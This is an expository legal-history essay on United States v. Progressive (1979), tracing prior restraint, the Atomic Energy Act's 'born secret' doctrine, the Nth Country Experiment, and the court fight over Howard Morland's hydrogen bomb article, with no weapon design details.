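# United States v. Progressive and the legal status of compiled public weapons information

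## The legal terms, and what putting facts together can add

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) is a court case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. At the government's request, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ordered the magazine, *The Progressive*, not to print it. The defendants said the article contained nothing that a diligent reader could not find in the public domain, which in secrecy disputes means information already available to the public, whatever its copyright status. The government denied this. It also argued that, even if the defendants were right, public facts that have been "drawn together, synthesized and collated" can do a harm that none of them does alone, and that the law may then suppress the result. The dispute is whether a compilation, meaning a new text assembled from items that are each already public, can be dangerous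 enough for the law to stop it.

### Prior restraint and the wartime exception

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. People who publish something unlawful normally face a libel suit or a criminal trial afterwards. A prior restraint is an order, obtained by the government, that forbids publication in advance. Anyone who then publishes is in contempt of court for disobeying the judge.

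The leading case on prior restraint is *Near v. Minnesota*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1931. A Minnesota statute let officials bring the publisher of a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper before a judge, who could shut the paper down unless the publisher proved that its charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives. The newspaper in the case had published nine editions, which mostly accused public officers of misconduct and of protecting criminals. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the Court, struck the statute down. He reasoned that if a legislature could make this publisher justify himself to a judge before printing, it could do the same to any publisher at any time, and would then be one step from a complete system of censorship. He drew the distinction between restraint and punishment from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century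 English jurist, who thought that a free press meant no restraint before publication and full responsibility afterward. Hughes accepted that the American guarantee also limits later punishment, but said its chief purpose was to prevent restraint in advance.

Hughes allowed exceptions, writing that in wartime nobody would question that a government might prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". The passage did not affect the outcome of *Near*, since the newspaper had printed no such thing, but judges drew on it in 1971 and 1979. A sailing date is a single fact that is secret until someone prints it, and an enemy can then act on it immediately. Hughes had no occasion to consider a text whose parts were all already available in libraries.

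### The Pentagon Papers test

In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making in Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused, six to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. The Court's brief unsigned opinion held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. All nine justices also wrote separately, and their reasons are in those individual opinions.

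The test that later courts and lawyers quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart thought the executive was right that some of the documents should stay secret. But he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people", which he required for an injunction. If an article about weapons helped a country build a bomb, the damage would be irreparable. But building the bomb would still take many people years of work, so it would be hard to show that the damage was "direct" and "immediate".

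Justice William Brennan set a stricter standard. The government would have to prove that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a ship already at sea, and conjecture about what "might" follow would never be enough. He wrote that even if modern weapons could justify suppressing, in peacetime, information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust", the government had not alleged anything of that kind in the case before him.

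White's opinion matters most for what came later. He voted for the newspapers even though he was confident that publication would do substantial damage. The government claimed, without a statute to support it, that it was entitled to an injunction whenever it could convince a court of a "grave and irreparable" danger. White reviewed the espionage laws and found that Congress had made certain disclosures crimes but had never authorized judges to forbid publication. In 1917 Congress had even removed a clause from the Espionage Act bill that would have let the President make it a crime to publish whole categories of defence information in wartime. White was therefore unwilling to allow the injunction, at least without "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". He also warned the press that a failed request for an injunction does not protect a newspaper from prosecution,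 and that he would have "no difficulty in sustaining convictions" on facts too weak to justify a restraint.

Several of the justices also discussed information that was already public. Justice William Douglas observed that numerous sets of the Pentagon Papers existed, under no apparent control. White doubted that an order against two newspapers could do much good when so many unauthorized people had access to the documents. Justice Thurgood Marshall recalled the old maxim that a court of equity (the kind of court that issues injunctions) "will not do a useless thing". These remarks help a compiler less than they help a publisher whose material is already public, because the government argues that the assembled version of a compilation is not yet public.

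### Three legal tools

American law distinguishes between classification by executive order, secrecy by subject matter, and the restraint or punishment of private speech, but people often confuse them.

Most secret information in the United States is secret because an official classified it under rules set by a president. *Executive Order 13526*, issued by Barack Obama in 2009, requires the official to have classification authority, to place the information in one of the listed categories, and to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. An agency may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that the separate items do not. But these rules don't cover notes that someone with no government ties takes in a public library, even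 if the notes are alarming.

For nuclear weapons Congress did something different. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which rewrote a law of 1946, it defined a category called Restricted Data. The definition now stands in title 42 of the United States Code, at section 2014(y). It takes in "all data concerning" any of these subjects:

- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which means chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
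- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

Data leave the category only if the government declassifies or removes them under a procedure in the Act.

The definition of Restricted Data does not require that the government own the data or that an official decide to classify it. Read literally, it means that if a physicist with no government connection works out something new about bomb design at home, the result is Restricted Data and is secret from that moment. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret", and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it is constitutional. The definition also has no exception for data that somebody has already published, which remains Restricted Data until it is officially declassified.

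Congress defined "design" broadly enough to include the research data behind a drawing, but it did not define "data". The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Restricted Data* substitutes "all information", which is hardly narrower. The statutory definition can be read to include or exclude a new arrangement of old facts. A government lawyer can argue that a correct account of how the parts of a weapon fit together is data concerning design, wherever the facts came from, while a publisher can argue that two facts from an encyclopedia do not become secret by appearing on the same page.

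Secrecy of this kind does not by itself stop anyone from talking. The government needs a criminal penalty or an injunction to do that, and the Atomic Energy Act provides for both.

Section 2274, *Communication of Restricted Data*, sets the penalties. It applies to anyone who has such data "lawfully or unlawfully", so the speaker need not have stolen or leaked anything. Under part (a), a person who communicates, transmits or discloses the data to harm the United States, or to give any foreign nation an advantage, can go to prison for life. Part (b) requires no such intent, only "reason to believe such data will be utilized" for either purpose. Its maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine; in 1979 the maximum fine was $10,000.

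Part (b) is the greater concern for journalists, who seldom want to injure the country but can expect to have foreign readers. "Any foreign nation" includes allies. In a journalist's favor, "will be utilized" is a stricter standard than the Espionage Act's "could be used." Section 2274 also omits the verb "publish," which Congress used in the statute on codes and ciphers that White quoted in 1971, so a defendant can argue that Congress was thinking of spies.

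Under section 2280 of the Code, the Attorney General may ask a court for a temporary or permanent injunction when the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work has since passed to the Department of Energy, judges that a person has violated the Act or is about to. The government therefore has statutory authority to seek an injunction against a bomb article that contains Restricted Data. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White had objected that no statute authorized the government's request.

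Section 2280 may not be the "express and appropriately limited" authorization that Justice White had in mind in New York Times v. United States. It covers violations of any provision of the Atomic Energy Act or of the Commission's regulations, and it does not mention the press. Nor can a statute lower the First Amendment's requirements. Justice Stewart noted in the same case that if Congress authorized civil proceedings against publication, the courts would still have to decide whether the law was constitutional.

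### What a compiler can add

Whether assembling public facts adds anything to them is partly a question about reasoning, and a harmless example makes it easier to see.

Suppose a company that makes kitchen scales has never mentioned coffee machines. In one year it posts 300 job advertisements, and public shipping records list several thousand deliveries to its warehouses. A blogger reads all of these, discards the advertisements for drivers and accountants, and keeps four for engineers who have worked with small pumps. Picking out what matters in this way is selection. She then notices that the four jobs are at a single plant, which has begun receiving heating elements and glass jugs from a supplier new to the company. Showing how these items fit together is connection. She concludes that the company will launch a coffee machine, probably before Christmas, because the deliveries jump in August.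 This is inference, because the conclusion doesn't appear in any of the advertisements or shipping records.

She may be wrong, since pumps, heating elements and jugs would suit a steriliser for babies' bottles just as well. She still has no way to confirm her conclusion. A safety certificate filed in the company's name might confirm it, as might a letter from the company's lawyers demanding that she take the post down.

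The phrase "only public facts" is more accurate at some of these steps than at others. After selection and connection, every sentence in her post can still link to a public record. The sentence about the coffee machine cannot, because it is new, although anyone with the same records and enough patience could have written it. She has disclosed something if the legal test is whether her conclusion was already public, but not if the test is whether the facts behind it were.

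Confirming a guess may add no new statement, but it gives a rival firm enough confidence to spend money acting on that guess. The owner of the secret can accidentally confirm the guess by objecting. A government that goes to court over an article runs the same risk.

Selection and connection may take more knowledge than the other two, though they can look like clerical work. The blogger had to know that pumps were worth noticing. The district court in 1979 gave weight to this kind of skill, remarking that the bomb article's writer had to "recognize relevant, as opposed to irrelevant, information" and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. If the work takes rare skill, the finished text gives readers something they could not easily have made themselves, but if it takes only time, suppressing one version just delays anyone who badly wants the answer.

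The post's value therefore depends on who reads it. A large competitor with its own analysts may have known about the coffee machine for months, while a two-person firm might save a season's work. Researchers who study AI models make this kind of comparison when they measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using a model. They measure it against a baseline of other resources, such as internet search or textbooks.

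## 1945 to 1978: public facts and bomb secrets before the case

Both sides of the 1979 case could draw on law from the 1940s. In 1945 a federal appeals court held that a man had not broken the Espionage Act by compiling public facts about American aircraft for Nazi Germany. The next year Congress created the category of Restricted Data, which the government later relied on.

### Heine and the aircraft reports

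Heine was a German-born American who had worked for Ford for most of his career, including nine years in Berlin and Cologne. Before he returned to the United States in May 1940, the German car company Volkswagenwerke asked him to find out what he could about the American automobile and aviation industries. Within weeks he was mailing reports on aircraft to addresses in New York and Lima, Peru, for forwarding to Germany. He read newspapers, magazines, technical catalogues and journals, wrote to manufacturers, talked to one or two factory employees, and questioned attendants at the New York World's Fair. He condensed this information into an account of the planes in production, the location and capacity of the factories, and the number of workers in them.

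A jury convicted Heine of conspiring to act as an unregistered foreign agent and of conspiring to violate the Espionage Act by sending abroad information "relating to the national defense". On appeal, Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Heine* (1945) upheld the foreign-agent conviction but reversed the espionage conviction. On the foreign-agent charge, Hand noted that Volkswagenwerke had never made an airplane, and he thought "nobody but a simpleton" could miss that the real client was the German government.

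The Espionage Act forbade sending defence information to the advantage of any foreign nation, friendly or hostile, so Heine's wish to help Germany could not decide the case. If his reports broke the law, sending the same reports to an ally in peacetime would break it too. Hand reasoned that if "national defense" meant everything useful in a war, it would be a crime to post a railway map to a British subject. Even on a narrower reading, limited to things like military aircraft, he found no offence. The Supreme Court had already indicated that people may pass on what the armed services publish, and Hand thought the same rule should apply to facts that the services had never tried to withhold. Heine's material was open to anyone "willing to take the pains to find, sift and collate it", and he could lawfully send abroad whatever he could lawfully publish at home.

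Hand held that it made no difference that Heine had combed through the material, arranged it and condensed it, because the statute was aimed at the substance of forbidden information, "not at the act of making it more readily available for use". He did not deny that a tidy report is useful to a foreign government, but he held that condensing and arranging public information did not give the kind of "advantage" covered by the statute.

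*The Progressive*'s lawyers relied on this opinion in 1979, but it is narrower than its best-known sentence suggests. Hand was interpreting a statute, and Congress can write a broader one. He also relied on consent, treating the services' silence as permission because they knew that manufacturers talked freely and had not asked them to stop. The government had not been silent about atomic bombs. Hand described no conclusion in Heine's reports that was missing from the sources. He approved the selection and connection of facts, and did not need to consider inference or confirmation. He declined to define a secret, calling the term "an equivocal word whose definition might prove treacherous". The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1946, and judges still use it. In 2008 the Eleventh Circuit cited Hand in a passage on information that the government had tried to keep from the public.

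### From "dissemination" to "control"

Six weeks after the *Heine* decision, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, traced the bill's history in a study that Congress published in 1980. The bill's section titled "Dissemination of Information" let basic scientific knowledge circulate freely, including knowledge of which results could be achieved. The commission could restrict the techniques for achieving them, but only "within the meaning of the Espionage Act". If those words had survived, Hand's reading of the Espionage Act would probably have applied to atomic information too.

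In January and February 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act had gaps, including that it did not stop people from communicating militarily valuable information "discovered or developed by private persons". In April the committee renamed the bill's section on information "Control of Information". It stopped trying to separate science from technique and instead created the category of Restricted Data. Everything about the bomb project had been secret during the war, and the new definition kept it all secret until the Commission chose to release it.

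Conservatives in the House wanted to go further, and some proposed returning the whole project to the Army for five years. A motion to send the bill back to committee failed by only nine votes. Truman signed the Act on August 1, 1946. It was the first American statute to set up a program restricting the spread of information, and the only other one is its 1954 successor, as Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information*. According to Relyea's *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*, the 1954 law let private companies into the nuclear business but left the information controls much as they were.

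The words "all data" were broad enough to cover private ideas, but Congress may not have thought this through. In 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark advised the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover work outside the government. He conceded that this reading had difficulties and suggested an amendment to remove the doubt. The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress, which took no action. Through the 1950s the Commission mostly avoided the problem by putting companies under contracts or access agreements, so that any Restricted Data they produced was already under its control.

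By 1964 some companies were doing sensitive research without such ties, and the Commission's staff drafted a rule for what they came to call "Private Restricted Data". Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Department of Justice, objected in 1965 that controlling private people's ideas was a drastic step, and that Congress would have said so plainly if it had intended to take it. Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, admitted that this argument had "substantial merit". He replied, largely on historical grounds, that the public and Congress had been intent on protecting "the secret of the bomb" in 1946, and that the Act should be read with that in mind. Parks and his colleagues eventually satisfied the Justice Department by removing the references to criminal penalties and citing the Act's injunction provision.

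The Commission published the draft in 1967, and the New York City Bar Association attacked it. The Association called the statutory support "fragile" and the rule unconstitutional, and argued that Congress had never clearly considered the question of private data. Patterson's testimony is evidence against that last claim, because he had explicitly raised private discoveries with the committee. But it is weak evidence of what the committee decided, because the final text does not address the question. The Commission shelved the rule in January 1969. The government had believed in the born secret doctrine for three decades when it sued *The Progressive* ten years later, but had never argued it in court.

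### The burned issue of *Scientific American*

The Commission had meanwhile shown that it could suppress an article without going to court. In early 1950, soon after Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, *Scientific American* commissioned a series on the subject. In the April article, Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had led the wartime theoretical division at Los Alamos, asked the country to reconsider Truman's decision. Bethe had shown his draft to colleagues, and through them it reached the Commission. Part of the issue was already in print when the Commission telegraphed the magazine to stop publication.

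According to Scientific American's 2020 account, its editor, Gerard Piel, asked which passages were objectionable, and the Commission replied that any details could compromise national security. The Commission eventually agreed to let the article run with what the magazine called "ritual deletions". On March 20, an agent named Alvin F. Ryan oversaw the burning of 3,000 printed copies and the melting of four printing plates, Scientific American reported elsewhere. Piel recalled that his colleague Donald Miller suggested the fire because somebody might piece shredded copies back together. Piel feared that an official would leak the story to Senator Joseph McCarthy, so he took it to the *New York Times*, which put it on the front page.

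The editors had not thought any of the deleted material was secret, according to The Press' *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), a New Zealand newspaper report. Piel said that some of it had appeared in print before, and Physics Today's *H bomb talk restricted* described the offending statements as "ostensibly unclassified". It also reported that the Commission had ordered its own scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the hydrogen bomb, because doing so might imply official approval. The worry was that scientists would confirm published guesses. Anyone could repeat a guess, but readers had reason to believe it when it came from a former head of theory at Los Alamos. The same worry made Piel's request hard to grant, since a list of the dangerous sentences would have shown him which ones were right.

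The episode is a poor legal precedent for either side because the magazine gave in, no judge saw the article, and the Commission never had to show that the deleted lines could hurt anyone. *The Progressive* would later be the first to refuse and make the government prove its case.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 officials were talking about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of further countries would acquire the bomb. That year the government's own weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment whose stated aim, as quoted by the Nuclear Museum, was to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible design from unclassified material alone.

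The laboratory began the project that spring with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. They agreed to give it half their time for a year, but it took nearly three. Robert Selden joined full time in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, put the total effort at about three years of one person's work, almost half of which went into writing reports.

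The participants could read only unclassified literature. They could ask the laboratory's staff to run experiments and calculations, but the staff could use only openly published techniques and could not volunteer information. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the reports, compared the staff to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road does go to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way. Every exchange with the supervising committee had to be in writing so that facial expressions could not give away an answer.

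The three also needed clearances to see weapons secrets, although the laboratory took care not to show them any. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, explains that this was because of the born secret doctrine. Livermore was applying the doctrine to a library exercise in the same years that Barrett was questioning it.

Dobson and Selden submitted their final design in December 1966. In April 1967 the laboratory told them to assume that someone had built and tested the device, and gave them the hypothetical results. The committee also gave them a party, with a cake welcoming them as the sixth member of the nuclear club. Frank later told Dobson that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the one at Hiroshima, according to the National Security Archive (2025). The judgment carries considerable weight because it came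 from experienced weapons designers, but they made it without building or testing the device.

The government then classified the work. Officials could say that the experiment had succeeded using only unclassified sources, but almost everything else about it was Secret. Someone joked that the briefing should be marked "Unclassified-Restricted Data". When the Department of Energy released part of the summary report in 1995, it withheld the entire bibliography, even though the publications listed were unclassified. The list contained no design, but it would have shown readers which publications had been useful, and the Department's reviewers evidently thought that selection worth protecting.

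The participants named two advantages they had over the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. They had the mass of relevant literature published since 1945, and they knew that a bomb could be built. The bombing of Hiroshima had made that second fact public. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off", and that the world's physicists could learn more from this than from anything else.

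The experiment is strong evidence that public sources were enough for a good physicist to reach a credible design for a fission weapon, the kind used in 1945. It did not show the same for the hydrogen bomb. The participants wrote that "we see no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing".

They were also unusual readers. Dobson and colleagues described the three as typical of the physicists Livermore hired, but Livermore hired selectively. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had the laboratory's computers and support staff. Nobody was supposed to help them, but their report has a section on what they took to be "possible security leaks", at the laboratory and in the open literature, so even this carefully controlled exercise may have drawn on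 leaked secrets as well as legitimately public facts.

Finally, they built nothing, because the rules excluded producing nuclear material, engineering and fabrication. Frank himself doubted the popular idea that a few pages could give a country the bomb, since he thought understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints. Unlike later trials of AI uplift, the experiment also had no comparison group, so it could not show how much of the result came from the literature and how much from the people reading it.

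### Students, and a senator's question

In the 1970s students began repeating Livermore's exercise on their own. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, wrote a bomb design from public information to show how easily an adversary might do the same. The government classified it. In May 1978 Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, wrote a paper based on a weapons document he had found in the public library at Los Alamos, and the Department of Energy classified that too.

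Neither student built or tested anything, so their papers are little evidence of whether the designs would have worked. They do show that the secrecy law could apply even to an amateur working in a library. Rotow's paper is the weaker example of a compilation, because he drew on a government document found on an open shelf. Energy officials apparently suspected that he could not have reached his results without a leak, which makes sense only if they doubted that innocent public sources were enough.

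The same year, at a hearing on a bill against terrorism, Senator John Glenn asked the Department whether information drawn from public sources could be put together "in such a way as to become classified". Donald Kerr, the acting head of its defence programs, replied that the first nuclear weapons had come from unclassified physics, and that the Department was concerned about "the assembly of information into a confirmed working design". He said that an author whose assembled work turned out to be Restricted Data would have no right to publish it outside the classification system. Kerr did not think there was any acceptable or practical way to restrict material already in libraries and in other countries' publications.

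Kerr's answer treated the individual pieces of information as unrestricted but the assembled design as secret, and the government took a similar position in court a year later. His answer also depended on the word "confirmed", and a private author can hardly confirm a weapon design without building the weapon.

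## March 1979: the hydrogen bomb article and the order against it

Howard Morland, whose article finally brought the born secret doctrine before a judge, was a freelance writer with no security clearance. He had an economics degree and had taken a few undergraduate science courses. He had served in the Air Force during the Vietnam War and had since worked as a commercial pilot and a carpenter.

### Reading, touring and asking

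In 1978 Morland was giving talks to opponents of nuclear power and wanted to turn their attention to the bomb. Morland (2005) told a law school symposium that he had imagined a model warhead he could open "like a book" in front of an audience, so he needed to find out what was inside one. In January 1978 he asked a group of students at the University of Alabama whether anybody knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and one gave a partly correct answer. He then looked the subject up in two encyclopedias and found that their drawings of a hydrogen bomb did not match.

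In the spring *The Progressive* gave Morland an assignment and $500 for travel. On unclassified tours he saw six of the seven factories that made bomb components, and learned everything about them "except what they make". He also interviewed five eminent people, but by his account none of them both knew the secret and was willing to help. In November, at the end of an interview at Los Alamos with a Manhattan Project veteran, he brought out one of the encyclopedia drawings and asked for more detail. The man mentioned something that the drawing left out. Morland was holding the other encyclopedia's drawing, and he suddenly saw how the two could belong to one design. By December he had a diagram ready for the magazine.

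Morland selected and connected information, inferred a good deal, and looked for confirmation as he went. In an affidavit he said he would "constantly ask knowledgeable people whether the diagrams were accurate". Kirkus Reviews, reviewing his 1981 book, described him as piecing together a mosaic from encyclopedias, college physics books, technical articles, interviews and plant visits. The printed sources are public in the ordinary sense, but a weapons veteran's answer to a well-chosen question is harder to classify because the next reader cannot look it up.

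Two of the government's experts, William Grayson and Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist and government consultant, suspected more than that. In an affidavit that the court kept secret, they charged that Morland must have had "a great deal of guidance" from people with access to secret designs. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) found nothing to justify the charge and noted that the government never prosecuted anyone. They were hardly neutral, since all four were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who had reviewed Morland's draft for the magazine, and one of them, Theodore Postol, became a defence witness. Still, Morland's own account of the conversation at Los Alamos puts his article between pure library research and a leak, though the lawyers on both sides argued as if it had to be one or the other.

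### How the article reached the government

Sam Day, the managing editor, sent drafts to outside reviewers, including physicists at Argonne. The physicists found serious technical errors, none of the numbers a designer would need, and a couple of ideas they had not thought of. Most of them saw no harm in publication. One, George Stanford, worried that the article would remove some of the hydrogen bomb's mystique and so prompt a country to start work it would not otherwise have begun. Day replied that removing the mystique was the main value of the article.

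Another copy went to a graduate student, who passed it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens had for years challenged his students to work out the secret, and none had succeeded. He called the magazine and urged the editors not to publish. When they refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy.

The editors then submitted the article to the Department themselves. According to the findings of the U.S. District Court, it arrived on February 27, 1979, with a letter from Day asking officials to verify its technical accuracy. Officials could hardly have answered without revealing something, and the government eventually sued.

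On March 1 the Department's general counsel told the editors by telephone that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary for defence programs, visited them and offered to help rewrite the sensitive passages so that the rest could appear. *Scientific American* had accepted a similar arrangement in 1950. *The Progressive*'s lawyer replied on March 7 that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued on March 8.

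The government wanted to delete only about a fifth of the article, which *Time* put at 3,350 words. One defence affidavit, which *The Progressive* excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* (May 1979), located the basic "secret" in just eleven lines of the manuscript. In a June ruling, the U.S. District Court listed the disputed concepts as separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. Morland recalled that he did not learn which concepts were in dispute until September, when he read censored versions of the secret court papers.

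The local federal judge disqualified himself, and Robert Warren of Milwaukee took the case. He granted a temporary order on March 9, before the defence had assembled its witnesses. At that hearing he said he would want to think hard "before I gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda, and spoke of a "recipe for a do-it-yourself hydrogen bomb". Over the following weekend James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned several newspapers to discourage them from printing the article. When an editor at the *Los Angeles Times* asked whether he cared about the precedent or the article itself, Schlesinger said he cared about both and that either "would be sufficient".

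### The government's two claims

The government's lawyers conceded that some of Morland's information was public, but they maintained that the article had a core that nobody had ever published. They also argued that the law allowed the government to censor information "originating in the public domain" once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it, provided that the result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

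If the claim about the core was true, the government had a fairly ordinary secret to protect and did not need the claim about compilation, on which its whole case otherwise rested. The lawyers also made an argument that lay between the two. Even if a fact was already in print somewhere, they said, a court should compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the new one. On this view, the danger came from explaining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

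In its brief, the government also argued more broadly, under the born secret doctrine, that parts of the article were Restricted Data even if they were Morland's "original work product". This argument did not require that publication cause harm, although the Act's penalties still depended on what the speaker intended or had reason to believe.

James Goodale, a lawyer and executive at the New York Times Company, attacked the compilation claim three days before the main hearing. In *'Born Classified'*, Goodale (1979) argued that all invention combines facts in the public domain, so the government was in effect claiming to own every new idea about atomic energy. This is a good objection to the breadth of the claim, but it is less helpful to a defendant who says his article contains nothing new, because an invention that combines known facts is still new. Goodale thought the facts of the case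 so unsympathetic that the magazine might do better not to press it to a final decision.

### Postol and Kidder against Bethe

The defence argued that the information was public, that the Atomic Energy Act therefore did not cover it, and that repeating it could not injure the country. It relied on Hand's *Heine* opinion to argue that condensing and rearranging public facts gives a foreign government no illegal advantage. It added that the Act did not authorize prior restraint and that, if it did, the provision was too vague and broad to be constitutional.

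The magazine turned first to Postol for the facts. He had never worked on weapons or seen secret information about them. He swore that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions "not within years, but within hours" from a diagram in the *Encyclopedia Americana*, printed with an article by Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors. In a second affidavit, he set out the reasoning, using textbooks and a published review article. This affidavit was meant to refute the government's compilation claim, but the government applied that claim to the affidavit itself. It insisted on censoring the document, complaining that Postol's use of "otherwise innocent references" divulged the classified part of Morland's article.

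Seven other physicists supported Postol in nearly identical statements, which therefore carry less weight than seven independent opinions would. According to the magazine's editors, five of the scientists who testified for it could not legally read Morland's article, because the Justice Department had refused three of them clearances before the hearing and the other two had declined on principle to seek them. Morland and the editors also had no clearances, so they could not see the secret filings in their own case or discuss them with their lawyers.

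Postol's estimate of "hours" also has a weakness, because he had read the answer before showing how easily one could find it. He and his colleagues admitted that some of Morland's ideas were new to them, but said they had never tried to work the problem out. Morland recalled hearing of an estimate that a capable physicist might need a year's thought.

Hans Bethe, whose article the Atomic Energy Commission had censored in 1950, was the government's most distinguished scientific witness. He swore that, despite some technical errors, Morland had correctly described the essential design and operation of hydrogen bombs. He said that the concepts did not appear in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programs knew them. An article by Bethe was one of the sources for Postol's first affidavit.

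People who work with secret information may find it hard to tell what others can deduce without it, as one defence affidavit pointed out. This made Ray Kidder an especially useful witness for the magazine, because he was a senior weapons physicist at Livermore who knew the secret and thought it had already got out. He called Rosengren's affidavit misleading and partly wrong. Rosengren had sworn that Morland described the basic design concepts of American thermonuclear weapons. This implied all the concepts and all the weapons, which Kidder said went too far.

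Kidder then continued the argument with Bethe in private letters between April and the late summer of 1979. Judge Warren never saw the letters, some of which were classified. Morland (2002) published them in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* after the government had released the classified ones. Kidder enclosed a bundle of documents, mostly published articles. Bethe replied that one article described an important physical idea without linking it to bombs, while another made the link vaguely but did not describe the idea. He thought a foreigner who put the two together "might possibly" see the point but would have to be very astute. He also found it somewhat reassuring that the most creative scientists do not read very much.

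Kidder answered that he and Bethe agreed about what each document said but disagreed about how likely someone was to collect them in one place, and what that person could deduce from the whole. He asked Bethe to imagine a study group set up by a country that seriously wanted a hydrogen bomb. It would have good physicists, since only a country able to build a fission bomb could use the secret, and it would search the literature systematically. Kidder saw no chance that such a group would overlook the articles or fail to deduce the secret from them. If the secret mattered as much as the government's cabinet officers had sworn, he argued, no country would look for it in a haphazard and amateurish way.

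Bethe agreed that Kidder had found the source of their disagreement. He still worried about what he called the second tier of industrial countries, whose scientists might not be quite good enough to get the idea alone. He thought Morland was serving it to them "on a platter". France had excellent physicists and badly wanted the weapon, but it had needed most of a decade after its first atomic bomb to develop a hydrogen bomb. Kidder replied that other obstacles could have slowed the French, who also did not have the recent articles. Bethe also thought that a seemingly easy route to the hydrogen bomb might tempt governments that had decided against nuclear weapons altogether.

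Kidder's final letter made two factual corrections, that the encyclopedia's drawings showed something the government's own guide treated as secret, and that a magazine article had cited a Soviet paper containing the physical idea. In his last note, Bethe wrote that he still disagreed about the French, but that on these two exhibits, "you are right". Kidder took this as a surrender, though Bethe had accepted only the two corrections. They weaken Bethe's sworn statement that the concepts were absent from public literature, but he never said that a second-tier country would have combined the published information.

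The defence's strongest argument combines Kidder's point with the problem of confirmation. Any country that could use Morland's article could also do the same reading, and with better physicists. But it could not get assurance from a library that Morland, an amateur, was right. The government had provided that assurance. In a memorandum filed secretly, its lawyers admitted that the lawsuit by its nature confirmed that the article was essentially correct. Rosengren had said much the same in a public affidavit, and according to Kidder, Postol was alarmed enough to wake the Department's director of classification at midnight on a weekend to warn him about it. This argument did not help the magazine much in March. To accept it, a judge would have had to tell the government that it had damaged its own case by suing, and Bethe reasonably asked Kidder whether officials should stop protecting every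 major secret for fear of drawing attention to it.

### Judge Warren's reasoning

Warren gave his opinion on March 26. He sided with the government on the main question of fact, finding that the article contained concepts that were vital to the bomb's operation and not "in the public realm".

Warren then considered the possibility that some of the information was already public. Even so, he reasoned, the author had needed skill to recognize what was relevant and to guess correctly. He compared this with G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. A person with knowledge and perseverance may work out a secret from public material without the secret being obvious to everyone else who has seen the same picture. That is surely right, but it answers Postol better than Kidder, because the readers Kidder had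 in mind were people like Taylor.

After reading the affidavits, Warren no longer treated the article as a recipe for a bomb. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since it takes a large industry and a group of imaginative scientists. His concern was now that the article could help a "medium size nation" move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". To show how an idea that seems obvious afterwards can hold up an able team, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s, who had left an elementary step out of their account of the chain reaction. No nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

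This is the best part of the opinion, because Warren identified a plausible way for a text with no blueprint to help somebody. A reader who knows which approach works can stop spending time on the others. His supporting evidence was weaker. He took the fact that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, some twenty-six years after the first American success, as a sign that the information was not easy to get. But some countries lacked the bomb because they did not want it or could not afford it. Bethe soon told Kidder that West Germany and Japan might well discover the principle, but that both had decided against nuclear weapons of any kind.

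Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland answered that the details were his evidence. He wanted to show that officials used a myth of secrecy to discourage criticism, and an inaccurate description would not have proved it. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, agreed with the judge on this, though he had not seen the article.

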